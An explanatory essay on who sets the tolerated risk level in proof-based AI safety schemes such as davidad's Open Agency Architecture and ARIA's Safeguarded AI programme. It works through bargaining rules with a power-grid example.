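# Who sets the tolerated level of risk when stakeholders bargain over AI plans

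## AI plans with a proven limit on risk, and where bargaining comes in

Some proposals for safe AI would let a powerful system act only on plans with a mathematically proven limit on risk. A plan here is a policy, a complete rule for what the system does in each situation it may meet. For example, a plan for running a regional power grid would determine which generators start, how much current each line carries and which districts lose supply in a shortage. The proof would show that the probability of the plan injuring someone in a given year is at most ε. A smaller ε requires wider safety margins and raises bills, while a larger one lets the operator load the lines more heavily and sell power more cheaply. The proof doesn't establish what ε should be, so someone has to choose it.

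The obvious candidates for setting the tolerated level of risk are a regulator, a democratic body such as a parliament or a citizens' assembly, the system's developer, and the people who bargain over which plan to run. These people bargain because they want different things. With a power grid, for example, the operator earns the savings, while the customers live under the lines. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, introduced the idea of settling such differences through a formal bargaining procedure, inside a system that also proves limits on risk, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022).

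### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple wanted an AI system strong enough to end what he calls the acute risk period without itself causing a catastrophe. This period is roughly the years in which someone could build an AI that nobody can control. His design separates jobs that a single large neural network might otherwise do together. One part of the system learns how the world works and what people want, another plans, and another acts in real time.

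The work starts with a world model, a formal description of the relevant part of the world. AI services that davidad calls modellers write it, and people check it piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code. Where science supports no single probability, the model keeps a range of them. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie expect something closer to a collection of models than to a single one, since it would include rival theories. For the grid, the model would have to cover at least the physics of the lines, the weather, demand, and the ways people come near live equipment.

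Stakeholders, the parties whose preferences the procedure counts, then state their desiderata, meaning what they want to happen or not happen. Other AI services, called elicitors, help them write these in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors instead look for gaps in the desiderata by generating futures that satisfy all of them but that people would still hate. For example, if customers ask that no district lose power for more than four hours at a time, a plan that cuts everyone off for three hours every evening would meet that request.

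The next step is to search for policies inside the world model using reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its score by trial and error. The search produces candidate policies for many different weightings of the desiderata. A simulator repeatedly tests each candidate against ways it could fail. A checking algorithm must then prove bounds on the policy's performance, and this machine-verifiable proof is the policy's certificate.

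Bargaining begins only at this stage. Software called the bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available policy is better for one stakeholder and worse for none. It may also draw lots between policies, using a public source of random numbers so that nobody can rig the draw. Many policies are Pareto-optimal, so the solver needs a further rule to choose among them, which the draft does not specify.

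In davidad's scheme, the stakeholders, not the solver, make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a proposed policy. They receive reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by weighted majority vote or by some other method that a weighted majority prefers.

A policy that passes runs for a limited time, but proposals differ widely on how long. In the 2022 draft, the founding coalition chooses the limit for the top-level policy, perhaps some decades. Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example, with a minute for the narrow systems that carry out the policy's instructions. The limit matters a good deal for ε, because a risk of one in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.3 per cent over thirty years but only about two in a million over a week. Whoever sets the time limit is therefore also setting part of the risk level.

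### Why the limits concern boundaries

Most of the desiderata in this scheme are prohibitions because, Dalrymple argues, human values are hard to write down completely and a temporary safeguard doesn't need all of them. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes specifying that no catastrophe occurs, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. Kolly and Segerie relay his analogy that you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels without understanding anything about music.

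The prohibitions are mostly on boundary violations, in which the AI's actions intrude on what belongs to someone else, such as their body or property, without consent. Dalrymple hopes to define these boundaries using Markov blankets, a statistical concept. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a thing from its surroundings. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. Skin is a rough example. This definition is appealing because it might apply to people, homes and institutions without a theory of what is good for each.

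It also leaves out some harms. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that the architecture could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the blanket and stopping it would mean crossing the boundary. The claim that the remaining prohibitions are enough for safety is a conjecture, which Dalrymple calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. He asks that certain measurable features of the future all stay "near 0", where zero means no violation, which again raises the question of how large ε may be.

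Dalrymple (2024) gives a more exact formulation in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme that grew out of the draft. His example is an upper bound on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. For a power grid, what this bound covers depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that the controller takes no action at all, the grid collapses, and a patient who dies because the AI cut power to a hospital might have died anyway, in which case the death would not count. If it means that the human operators carry on as before, the same death does count. Two parties who interpret "nothing" differently could therefore agree on ε and still disagree about how much danger they had accepted.

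### What a certificate proves

A certificate lets people use a proof without trusting whoever found it. Dalrymple takes the idea from certifying algorithms, which return an answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to check it. An untrusted AI can do the hard search for a proof, and people need to understand only the checker. The typical statement has the form "if condition A holds at the start, then the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range." For the grid, A would describe the lines and safety equipment at the start of the year, and B would be that the plan has injured someone by the end of the year.

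All of this holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on the wider family of such approaches, give a simple way to think about the gap. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, over n steps. A policy that provably keeps to its specification in the model then does so in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. When the proof itself allows a risk of ε, the total risk can be as high as

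ε + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

For a grid with hourly steps, 8,760 of them in a year, and a δ of one in a million, which seems generous to the modellers, the second part comes to about 0.87 per cent. If the stakeholders have agreed on an ε of one in 10,000, the allowance for a faulty model is about 87 times as large as ε. This is a worst-case bound, since most errors in a model injure nobody, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues would rather put the uncertainty into the model itself, where it openly weakens the proven bound. They also want monitors that look for signs of a wrong model while the system runs, and a backup controller to take over, because switching off something like a grid is itself dangerous. Still, when ε is already much smaller than the plausible error of the model, reducing it further does little to lower the total bound on risk.

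Certificates also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues call a bound sound if the true probability of failure within the model cannot exceed the stated figure. A weaker kind of verification gives an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows, but doesn't guarantee how close the estimate is when the computation stops. Dalrymple widened his programme in 2024 to include some methods of this weaker kind. So a regulator who demands "at most one in 100,000" should also say which kind of evidence counts.

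Sceptics have reason to doubt that anyone can produce certificates for something as large as a power grid. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found it quite implausible that anybody could build a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought that a good enough simulation of the world would cost far more than Dalrymple's estimate, which was below the cost of the Large Hadron Collider. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She hopes to use neural certificates instead. These are compact mathematical objects that an AI learns from data, and a small trusted program can check them with far less computation than it takes to find them. The discussion of bargaining below assumes that some such method works.

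### Three places where a risk level can enter

Suppose the search finds three grid plans with proven yearly limits on risk of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, each cheaper to run than the one before.

Someone can fix ε before the bargaining starts, as a cap that the bargainers cannot trade away. A cap of one in 100,000 rules out the cheapest plan before the solver runs, and the operator cannot get it reinstated by offering the customers a share of the savings. Dalrymple's preferred safety test uses a cap of this kind. A system goes into use only if, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent. The test leaves p unspecified, so someone still has to choose it.

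Without a cap, all three plans go into the solver. Customers score the riskier plans lower, the operator scores them higher, and the solver's rule turns those scores into a deal. The deal determines ε, so nobody has to state a tolerated level of risk. The deal can also be a lottery between plans. A lottery that picks the riskiest plan one time in twenty and the safest one otherwise has an average risk of about one in 168,000, well under the cap just mentioned, even though the riskiest plan breaks that cap. Whoever sets a cap therefore has to specify whether it applies to each plan or only to the average.

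Stakeholders can still influence the tolerated level of risk at the review, where they vote yes or no on a single plan with a single risk figure. They can push for a lower risk only by refusing until the solver offers a different plan. If they never agree, they get the fallback, which in this scheme is the world as it would have gone without the plan. The level of risk they tolerate varies with the fallback they compare the plan to. A risk of one in 10,000 looks excellent next to a human-run grid that injures somebody every few years, but poor next to one with a clean record.

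A regulator's most natural role is to set the cap on risk. It can also examine the assumptions behind a developer's risk estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries must disclose all such assumptions, which the regulator or the public can then challenge. A democratic body could set the cap after deliberation or hold the vote at the end. The weighted vote in the 2022 draft does not by itself make the process democratic, because that depends on who can vote and how much each vote counts.

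The stakeholders bargain inside the solver, and in the 2022 draft they also vote at the review. The draft does not specify who they are. Kolly and Segerie ask whether they would be countries, religions, companies or people not yet born, and how anyone would weigh them or measure their losses. In the same post, Dalrymple accepts that his approach needs a substantive answer about who gets high bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. A democratic body might therefore take part in the bargaining as well as oversee it.

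Developers who train the policies decide which risk bounds to aim for, and so which plans stakeholders can bargain over. Their role is easy to overlook because they act first and don't have to announce their choices. A developer that searches only for plans with a risk bound below one in a million has set a cap on the risk, while one that never looks for bounds below one in 10,000 has set a floor.

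Where bargaining enters the process also affects people who take no part in it. A cap on the probability of injuring anyone covers a passing driver as much as a customer. If the bargaining happens inside the solver instead, the driver's injury counts only to the extent that some stakeholder cares about it.

### From the draft to a funded programme

In March 2024 Dalrymple noted on his draft that it was "largely outdated" by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, though he still regards the newer scheme as an open agency architecture. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funding body sponsored by the British government. It was less ambitious than the draft. Instead of one policy acting on the whole world, Dalrymple planned "gatekeepers" for particular domains, each of which would check an AI system against a model of its own domain. His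 first examples included supply chains, clinical trials and balancing electricity grids.

The thesis assigns the question of risk levels to one of its technical areas, TA1.4, "sociotechnical integration". Its teams were to develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, to suggest quantitative bargaining solutions, and to make go/no-go decisions about deployment. These tasks match the cap, the solver and the review almost exactly. Dalrymple does not say which takes priority when they conflict, for example when bargaining produces a level of risk that the deliberating public has ruled out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leans towards the public. Under its definition of a guaranteed safe system, "collective deliberation" should ideally determine the risk criteria, though the word "ideally" leaves room for other arrangements.

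In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million later for studies of the systems' effects on society. The call's open problems included how a group should deliberate about risk thresholds, and which bargaining solutions could handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and risk tolerances. ARIA also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which engineers in nuclear energy and aviation use to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. These curves show a weakness of using a single ε, which treats a plan that might injure one lineman the same as a plan that might injure a thousand residents if the probabilities match.

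ARIA funded six teams, listed with their projects on its *Safeguarded AI* page for the area. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is working on combining people's safety preferences using social choice theory, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on specifications produced through deliberation. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that obeys the law. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how organisations that develop advanced AI could use AI in their own governance. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, computer scientists at Birmingham, are working with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center on ways to verify safety without revealing private information. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to build a research field around better formal models of society.

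Going by the titles, Brill's project on voting theory and Ovadya's on public deliberation come closest to the question of who sets ε, though no title mentions bargaining.

### The change of direction

The machine-learning part of the programme, TA2, was to train the systems that would produce certified policies. ARIA (2025) invited bids for a single £18 million grant for this work, due by 1 October 2025, but then abandoned the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon be developed without his funding, and that the programme probably would not have found a suitable team. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools in TA1 instead.

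According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. First-phase projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

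In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives as a further reason that a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. She keeps TA1.4, including the question of how to make choices about acceptable risk that the people affected see as legitimate. She still lists quantitative bargaining solutions, but adds that the parties' attitudes to risk may not be known exactly. Her description of the area no longer includes the go/no-go decisions from the earlier thesis.

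The move to cybersecurity probably matters more to the question of ε than the cancelled grant does. Someone who verifies a firewall normally wants a proof that a given fault cannot occur within the model, which leaves little risk to bargain over, whereas a grid always carries some risk. ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but the programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has dropped the call through which it had planned to expand work on physical systems such as grids.

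## How a bargaining rule picks a risk level

The 2022 draft does not specify which rule the solver should use to choose among Pareto-optimal plans. In the power grid example below, those plans cover every risk level from 0.25 to 1 per cent a year. Economists have studied such rules since 1950, and the risk levels they produce here differ by a factor of four.

### Gains over a fallback

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) set out the problem in the form that most later theorists use. It starts from the set of outcomes the parties could agree on, with a utility for each party, and the utility of the fallback to each party. A party prefers the option with the higher average utility, whether the options are gambles or sure things. Party i's gain from a plan, gᵢ, is the plan's utility to that party minus the fallback's.

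Nash assumed two highly rational people who bargain equally well and fully know each other's preferences. Few real stakeholders fit that description, but a solver given everyone's stated preferences comes closer to it than most human negotiations do.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known alternative to Nash's own rule. With two others that welfare economists often use, that makes four candidates for the solver:

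- The maximum-sum rule picks the plan with the largest total gain, g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.
- The Nash rule picks the plan with the largest product of gains, g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ, among plans that leave nobody below the fallback.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from bᵢ, the largest gain party i could get from any plan that leaves nobody below the fallback. It picks the Pareto-optimal plan at which g₁/b₁ = g₂/b₂ = … = gₙ/bₙ.
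- The leximin rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible (it maximises min gᵢ), then the next smallest, and so on.

With three or more parties, sometimes no Pareto-optimal plan gives everyone the same fraction. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to these cases by applying leximin to the fractions gᵢ/bᵢ.

### The grid example

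Suppose an operator and its customers must choose ε for an AI plan that will run a regional grid for a year. Plans exist at every risk level from 0 to 1 per cent. Let x be ε divided by 1 per cent, so x runs from 0 to 1.

The operator gains 10√x million pounds, because extra risk lets it load the lines more heavily and the first increases in risk save the most. The customers gain 6√x from cheaper bills minus 6x in expected harm. Both sides get zero if there is no deal.

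These numbers are invented. An expected harm of £6 million at a risk of 1 per cent implies damage of £600 million if the violation happens, which is closer to a fire at a city substation than to an injury to one lineman. Counting gains in pounds also treats both sides as indifferent to uncertainty, though few people are.

If s = √x, the operator's gain is 10s and the customers' gain is 6s − 6s². The customers' gain peaks where its slope, 6 − 12s, is zero, which is at s = 1/2, or x = 0.25. Below that level, more risk benefits both sides. Above it, more risk increases the operator's gain but reduces the customers' gain, so the Pareto-optimal levels run from 0.25 to 1 per cent.

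Leximin is the easiest rule to apply. The customers always gain less than the operator, so the rule maximises their gain, which sets the tolerated risk at 0.25 per cent.

The Nash rule maximizes the product 10s × (6s − 6s²) = 60(s² − s³). Its slope is zero where 2s = 3s², so s = 2/3 and x = 4/9, or about 0.44 per cent.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The operator could gain at most £10 million, at x = 1, and the customers £1.5 million, at x = 0.25. Setting 10s/10 equal to (6s − 6s²)/1.5 gives s = 4s − 4s², so s = 3/4 and x = s² = 0.5625. Each side gets 75 per cent of its maximum.

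The total gain, 16s − 6s², is still rising at s = 1, the upper end of the range, so the maximum-sum rule selects s = 1.

| Rule | ε per year | Operator's gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.25% | £5.00m | £1.50m |
| Nash | 0.44% | £6.67m | £1.33m |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.56% | £7.50m | £1.13m |
| Maximum sum | 1.00% | £10.00m | £0 |

If riskier plans existed, the maximum-sum rule would pick a higher risk level, about 1.8 per cent, which would leave the customers £2.67 million worse off than with no deal. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, it does not guarantee any party an outcome at least as good as no deal.

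The stakeholders' views on the value of electricity and the badness of injury stay the same throughout this example. Only the line of code that sets the bargaining rule changes, so whoever writes that line has already chosen much of the risk level. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on game theory and reinforcement learning, makes a similar point about the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and smallest-gain rules. It treats them as different ways of turning several objectives into one score, and describes picking one as "choosing an axiom, not an optimiser".

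The deals in the table also rule out payments from the operator to the customers. In Nash's analysis, parties who share a currency that both value equally choose whatever makes the total largest and split the profit evenly. On the grid, that means running at 1 per cent and paying the customers £5 million, more than three times what they get from any deal in the table. The money would go to all the customers, although only some of them would suffer burns. With payments allowed, Kalai–Smorodinsky and leximin also lead to 1 per cent and an even split, so permitting compensation can move ε further than the choice between those rules does.

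### What separates Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky

Nash did not start from the product of gains. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, and proved that only the product rule meets them all:

- The parties never settle on a plan when another would be better for both.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- The units in which someone's utility is measured make no difference.
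- If the parties would choose a plan from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it.

Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof works as follows for the grid. Dividing the operator's gain by £6.67 million and the customers' gain by £1.33 million gives each side exactly 1 under the 0.44 per cent plan. In these units the two gains add up to 6s − 4.5s², which never exceeds 2. If every split adding up to 2 or less were available, the two sides would be in identical positions, so they would have to take 1 each. The real plans all lie within this larger set, and the 0.44 per cent plan gives exactly that split. By independence, the parties should choose it from the real plans too.

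Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity condition. If new options improve what one party can get at any given level of the other's gain, and the most the other could gain stays the same, the first party must not end up worse off. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among rules that satisfy the less controversial conditions, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

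Both conditions sound reasonable, and the grid shows what happens when a rule violates either one. Suppose first that the developer's search turns up no plans above 0.6 per cent. The Nash rule still picks 0.44. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice drops from 0.56 to 0.46 per cent, even though the 0.56 plan is still on the list, because the operator's best possible outcome has fallen from £10 million to £7.75 million. An operator that understands this has a reason to add risky plans to the list that it doesn't expect anyone to accept, provided they leave the customers no worse off than no deal.

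Suppose all the missing plans are available again and the region opens a better burns unit. Injuries from the riskier plans become less severe, so above a risk of 0.36 per cent the customers' gain is 2.16 − 1.2s instead of 6s − 6s². No plan has become worse for anyone, but the Nash choice rises from 0.44 to 0.81 per cent and the customers' gain falls from £1.33 million to £1.08 million. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky the risk also rises, from 0.56 to 0.64 per cent, but the customers' gain increases to £1.20 million.

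It would be hard to explain to the customers why a new hospital unit had left them worse off. For a public decision about risk, that seems to favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as long as someone other than the operator controls which options are included.

### Weights and seats

The asymmetric Nash rule can give some parties more weight than others. It maximises g₁ᵃ × g₂ᵇ, where a and b are the bargaining weights. On the grid, with a for the operator and b for the customers, the solution is s = (a + b)/(a + 2b). Starting from equal weights, doubling the operator's weight raises ε from 0.44 to 0.56 per cent, which happens to match the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Doubling the customers' weight instead lowers it to 0.36 per cent. For any weights, ε stays between 0.25 and 1 per cent, because both sides would prefer to move back into that range from any point outside it.

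In ordinary haggling, weights can reflect patience. Garrido-Merchán describes a standard model in which two people take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's size by δ. Whoever proposes first gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). That is two-thirds when δ is 0.5 but only 50.25 per cent when δ is 0.99, so very patient bargainers end up close to the equal-weight Nash split. If one side is less patient, it gets less. When a solver computes the split, the parties don't exchange offers, so an operator that is losing money every month has no special reason to give way. The designers must therefore choose the weights and defend them.

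They can also change the weights without meaning to. Suppose they split the customers into two identical groups, northern and southern, each with its own seat and half of the gains. The product now contains the customers' gain twice, so the Nash choice falls to 0.36 per cent, as if someone had doubled their weight. Under the Nash rule, then, disputes over who gets a seat are partly about ε. The other three rules give the same answers as before.

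### Why the draft allows lotteries

davidad gives no reason for letting the solver draw lots between plans, but bargaining theory offers two.

The first is technical. Nash's proof requires the set of possible gains to be convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. Allowing lotteries over plans guarantees this, since a coin toss between two plans is worth the average of the two to each party. Without lotteries, two different plans could tie for the largest product, or no plan might give both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. The search in the 2022 draft tries various weightings of the desiderata, which would probably produce plans with gaps between them that lotteries would fill.

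The other reason is fairness. If the grid needs one high-voltage line, and it must run through either the northern district or the southern one, no single plan treats the two alike, but a coin toss gives each the same chance of getting the line. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in trained systems, too, randomising can produce a fairer result than any policy that always acts the same way. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might be a random draw after which only one party benefits.

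However, a lottery between two plans is a poor substitute for a good plan with an intermediate level of risk. Tossing a coin between the 0.25 and 1 per cent plans gives the operator an average of £7.5 million and the customers £0.75 million, at an average risk of 0.625 per cent. The single plan at 0.56 per cent gives the operator the same £7.5 million and the customers £1.13 million, with less risk.

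The timing of the vote is also a problem. In the 2022 draft, stakeholders vote at the review on "the currently proposed policy", which suggests that they vote after the draw. The southern district might well agree to the coin toss, lose it, and then vote against the line. Voting on the lottery itself, before the draw, would avoid this.

### Can boundaries identify the fallback?

All of these calculations set the fallback at zero for both sides. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues that bargaining theory lacks the concept needed to determine the fallback. Utility has no natural zero, so theorists usually assume a fixed point that the parties return to if talks fail. But what happens outside a negotiation often depends on what people do inside it. For example, if someone threatens you in a business meeting, you may go to the police instead of going home.

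A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, as a house protects people who can leave the talks and go home. Critch calls such protections boundaries, and his examples include skin, front doors and national borders. He proposes identifying the fallback by the protections that already exist when the talks begin.

The idea has more precedent in bargaining theory than this suggests. In his opening paragraph, Nash restricted his paper to cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which is effectively a boundary. The later mathematics represents this assumption only as a zero, so it is easy to forget. Critch is right that it needs attention in a case like the grid, where the operator could expose people to danger without asking them.

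The boundary affects the result because it determines which fallbacks are legitimate. Another way to set the fallback is to use what each party would do if it acted alone. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) takes this approach to training neural networks. Its method divides a network's parameters among several players, each with its own objective, finds an equilibrium in which they do not cooperate, and uses that as the fallback for a Nash bargain. On the grid, an operator acting alone would run at 1 per cent and collect its £10 million. It could not do better by bargaining, so ε would stay at 1 per cent. If imposing that risk without consent crosses a boundary, this fallback is illegitimate, and the customers can bargain over their consent.

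But ruling out one fallback doesn't settle which of the others applies. The operator might carry on with today's human-run service, or it might switch off its own lines, which invades nobody's body or property. Suppose that a shutdown would leave the customers £2 million a year worse off than they are today and cost the operator nothing. The Nash choice rises from 0.44 to 0.65 per cent, because the customers now have more to lose without a deal. If the shutdown also costs the operator £10 million, the choice returns to 0.44 per cent. Which of these cases applies depends on the operator's licence and on whether the law obliges it to keep supplying power, not on boundaries.

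Today's service also complicates the idea, because human-run grids sometimes injure people and so don't keep every boundary intact. A fallback with no violations might require having no grid. One reader of Critch's essay suggested that a failed bargain may lead to a new one at a higher level of conflict, behind tighter boundaries. The fallback would then be partly a result of bargaining. Boundaries seem useful for excluding threats, but somebody still has to specify what happens when talks fail. In this example, that choice can change ε more than doubling either party's weight does.

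### Whose numbers go into the solver

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules depend only on how each party ranks plans and gambles between them. If a party multiplies all its utilities by ten, neither answer changes. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the multiplication cancels out of the fraction gᵢ/bᵢ, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that the rule gives up scale invariance. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies the rule to machine learning, correctly lists scale invariance among its axioms.

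Leximin and the maximum-sum rule need the parties' utilities to be on a common scale. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) acknowledge this for a related family of egalitarian rules, which give cooperating parties equal gains in "interpersonally compared utilities". A solver using such a rule must be told how much a pound's worth of gain to the operator counts relative to a pound's worth to a household.

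Programmers often answer this question without noticing, by rescaling each party's scores to run from 0 to 1. On the grid, this rescaling raises the tolerated risk under leximin from 0.25 to 0.56 per cent and lowers it under the maximum-sum rule from 1 to 0.39 per cent. Leximin, which gave the lowest risk level of the four rules before rescaling, now gives a higher one than the maximum-sum rule.

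Even with an agreed scale, the solver depends on what people report. Under the Nash rule, customers who overstate the expected harm by a third, claiming 8x instead of 6x, lower ε to 0.25 per cent, exactly the level they want. If they double the true figure, ε falls to 0.11 per cent and they are no better off than if they had told the truth. The operator can misreport too. If it claims that its savings grow in direct proportion to risk, as 10x instead of 10√x, ε rises to 0.56 per cent. The elicitors in the 2022 draft help people express what they want, which is different from detecting exaggeration.

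Dalrymple describes the bargaining mechanism as "a bit like the S-process" in a roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published with their account of his plan. He lists working out the mechanism's details among the steps needed before AI companies could commit to the scheme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, uses the S-process to divide grant money. Advisers draw curves showing how much they value each additional dollar for each applicant. Software simulates where the money would go, the advisers discuss the results and redraw their curves, and the funders make the final adjustments.

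This way of eliciting preferences would suit the grid quite well. The operator and customers could draw curves over risk levels, see what ε follows from them, and reconsider. The comparison is weaker for the bargaining itself. Advisers who disagree about two charities can fund both, but the operator and customers share one set of lines, and the ε they settle on applies to everybody near those lines.

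### Bargaining solutions computed so far

In its 2024 call, Dalrymple's programme asked for methods that explore the Pareto frontier with multi-objective reinforcement learning and find the policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". Researchers have since computed bargaining solutions in several related settings, though the parties are often training objectives rather than people.

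*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) probably comes closest to a stakeholder procedure. Its framework predicts the outcomes of each possible action, estimates how much each stakeholder would value them, and applies several rules, including Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and maximin, which maximises the smallest score. The paper tests the framework on loan decisions, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator, and on a health programme for infants, with a care provider, a policymaker and a parent.

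In the loan case, the strategies aimed at prediction alone did well on accuracy but worse on fairness between groups and on the variety of actions they recommended. Making the stakeholders' scores more self-interested sharpened the conflict between performance and fairness. No actual bank or parent took part. The authors wrote the preferences themselves from rules of thumb and added random noise. They also assume that stakeholders report their preferences honestly, and leave strategic exaggeration to future work.

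The framework scores every bargaining rule on a set of measures, such as accuracy and fairness, and adopts the one with the best weighted total. This doesn't solve the problem in the grid example, because it moves the choice of rule to whoever sets the weights. A grid operator who gave most of the weight to cost savings would tend to end up with a rule that tolerates more risk.

Other work uses the Nash rule inside an algorithm. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a procedure for training a language model on several rewards at once. At each step, the procedure calculates how each reward would change the model, then solves a small Nash bargaining problem to weight these changes. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to judge compromises among several decision-makers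 who each have several objectives, because the usual measures were designed for one decision-maker.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, the parties are groups of people, and each group's gain is a reduction in the errors that a prediction model makes about it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule determines a unique error level for every group, but several different models may achieve those levels, and the rule does not select among them. Similarly, two grid plans could give the operator and the customers identical gains while one shifts more of the danger to drivers passing under the lines. All four rules would rank those two plans equally.

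## How differing attitudes to risk change the bargain

The grid figures so far count gains in pounds, so they treat a sure loss of £100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £100,000 as equivalent. Most households would pay more than £100 to avoid that chance, a preference economists call risk aversion. Expected-utility theory represents it with a concave utility function, which gets flatter as money increases. The solver in the 2022 draft works with each stakeholder's utilities, so attitudes to risk can change ε even when everyone agrees about the facts.

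### Dividing a sure sum

The classic result is that risk aversion hurts the bargainer who has it. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved this in 1981 for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. As Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, replacing one bargainer with a more risk-averse one benefits the opponent.

Suppose two people divide £1 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral, with utility equal to the amount received. The other is cautious and gets utility √m from m pounds. The Nash rule maximises the product of their utilities, √m × (1 − m), which requires 1/(2m) = 1/(1 − m), so m = 1/3. The cautious person gets 33p and the other gets 67p. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires √m = 1 − m, which gives the cautious person 38p.

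Suppose a risk-neutral person and a cautious one have each been offered 50p and are deciding whether to hold out for 60p, at the risk of ending up with nothing. The risk-neutral person will hold out if the chance of success is above 83 per cent, while the cautious one needs at least 91 per cent. When a solver divides the money, neither person haggles, but the Nash rule still gives the same advantage to the one who minds a breakdown less.

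A square-root utility has the same effect as halving a party's weight in the asymmetric Nash rule. If the grid operator were close to bankruptcy and valued its gain from a deal at the square root of the amount in pounds, the Nash choice would fall from 0.44 to 0.36 per cent, and customers would get a safer grid because the operator was desperate for an agreement.

Rausser and Simon argue that the classic result is less robust than its reputation suggests. It compares two people when one is more averse than the other to every possible gamble, but the Nash rule depends on their aversion to gambles with bad outcomes, above all a breakdown of the talks. Rausser and Simon show that one person can be more risk-averse than another about all gambles except those that include a breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent.

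Suppose two people are splitting £1. One values every penny equally, while the other values each penny equally up to 60p and has no use for more. The second person is more risk-averse, and would prefer a sure 60p to an even chance of 40p or 80p. The Nash rule still gives that person 50p, because the 60p limit lies above the agreed share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them only 37.5p, because it measures each side's gain against the best outcome that side could get.

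Whoever elicits stakeholders' attitudes to risk would need to ask about gambles in which the respondent might end up with no deal, or with something worse. Questions about gambles between a good outcome and a very good one would reveal little about how a Nash solver should treat the respondent.

### When the deal itself is a gamble

A plan for a power grid will probably lower everyone's bills, but with probability ε it will injure someone or burn down a substation. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed that the classic result can reverse when agreements carry risks like these instead of providing a sure sum of money. If an agreement may leave you worse off than no agreement, the other side has to compensate you for that risk, and the more risk-averse you are, the better the terms you need.

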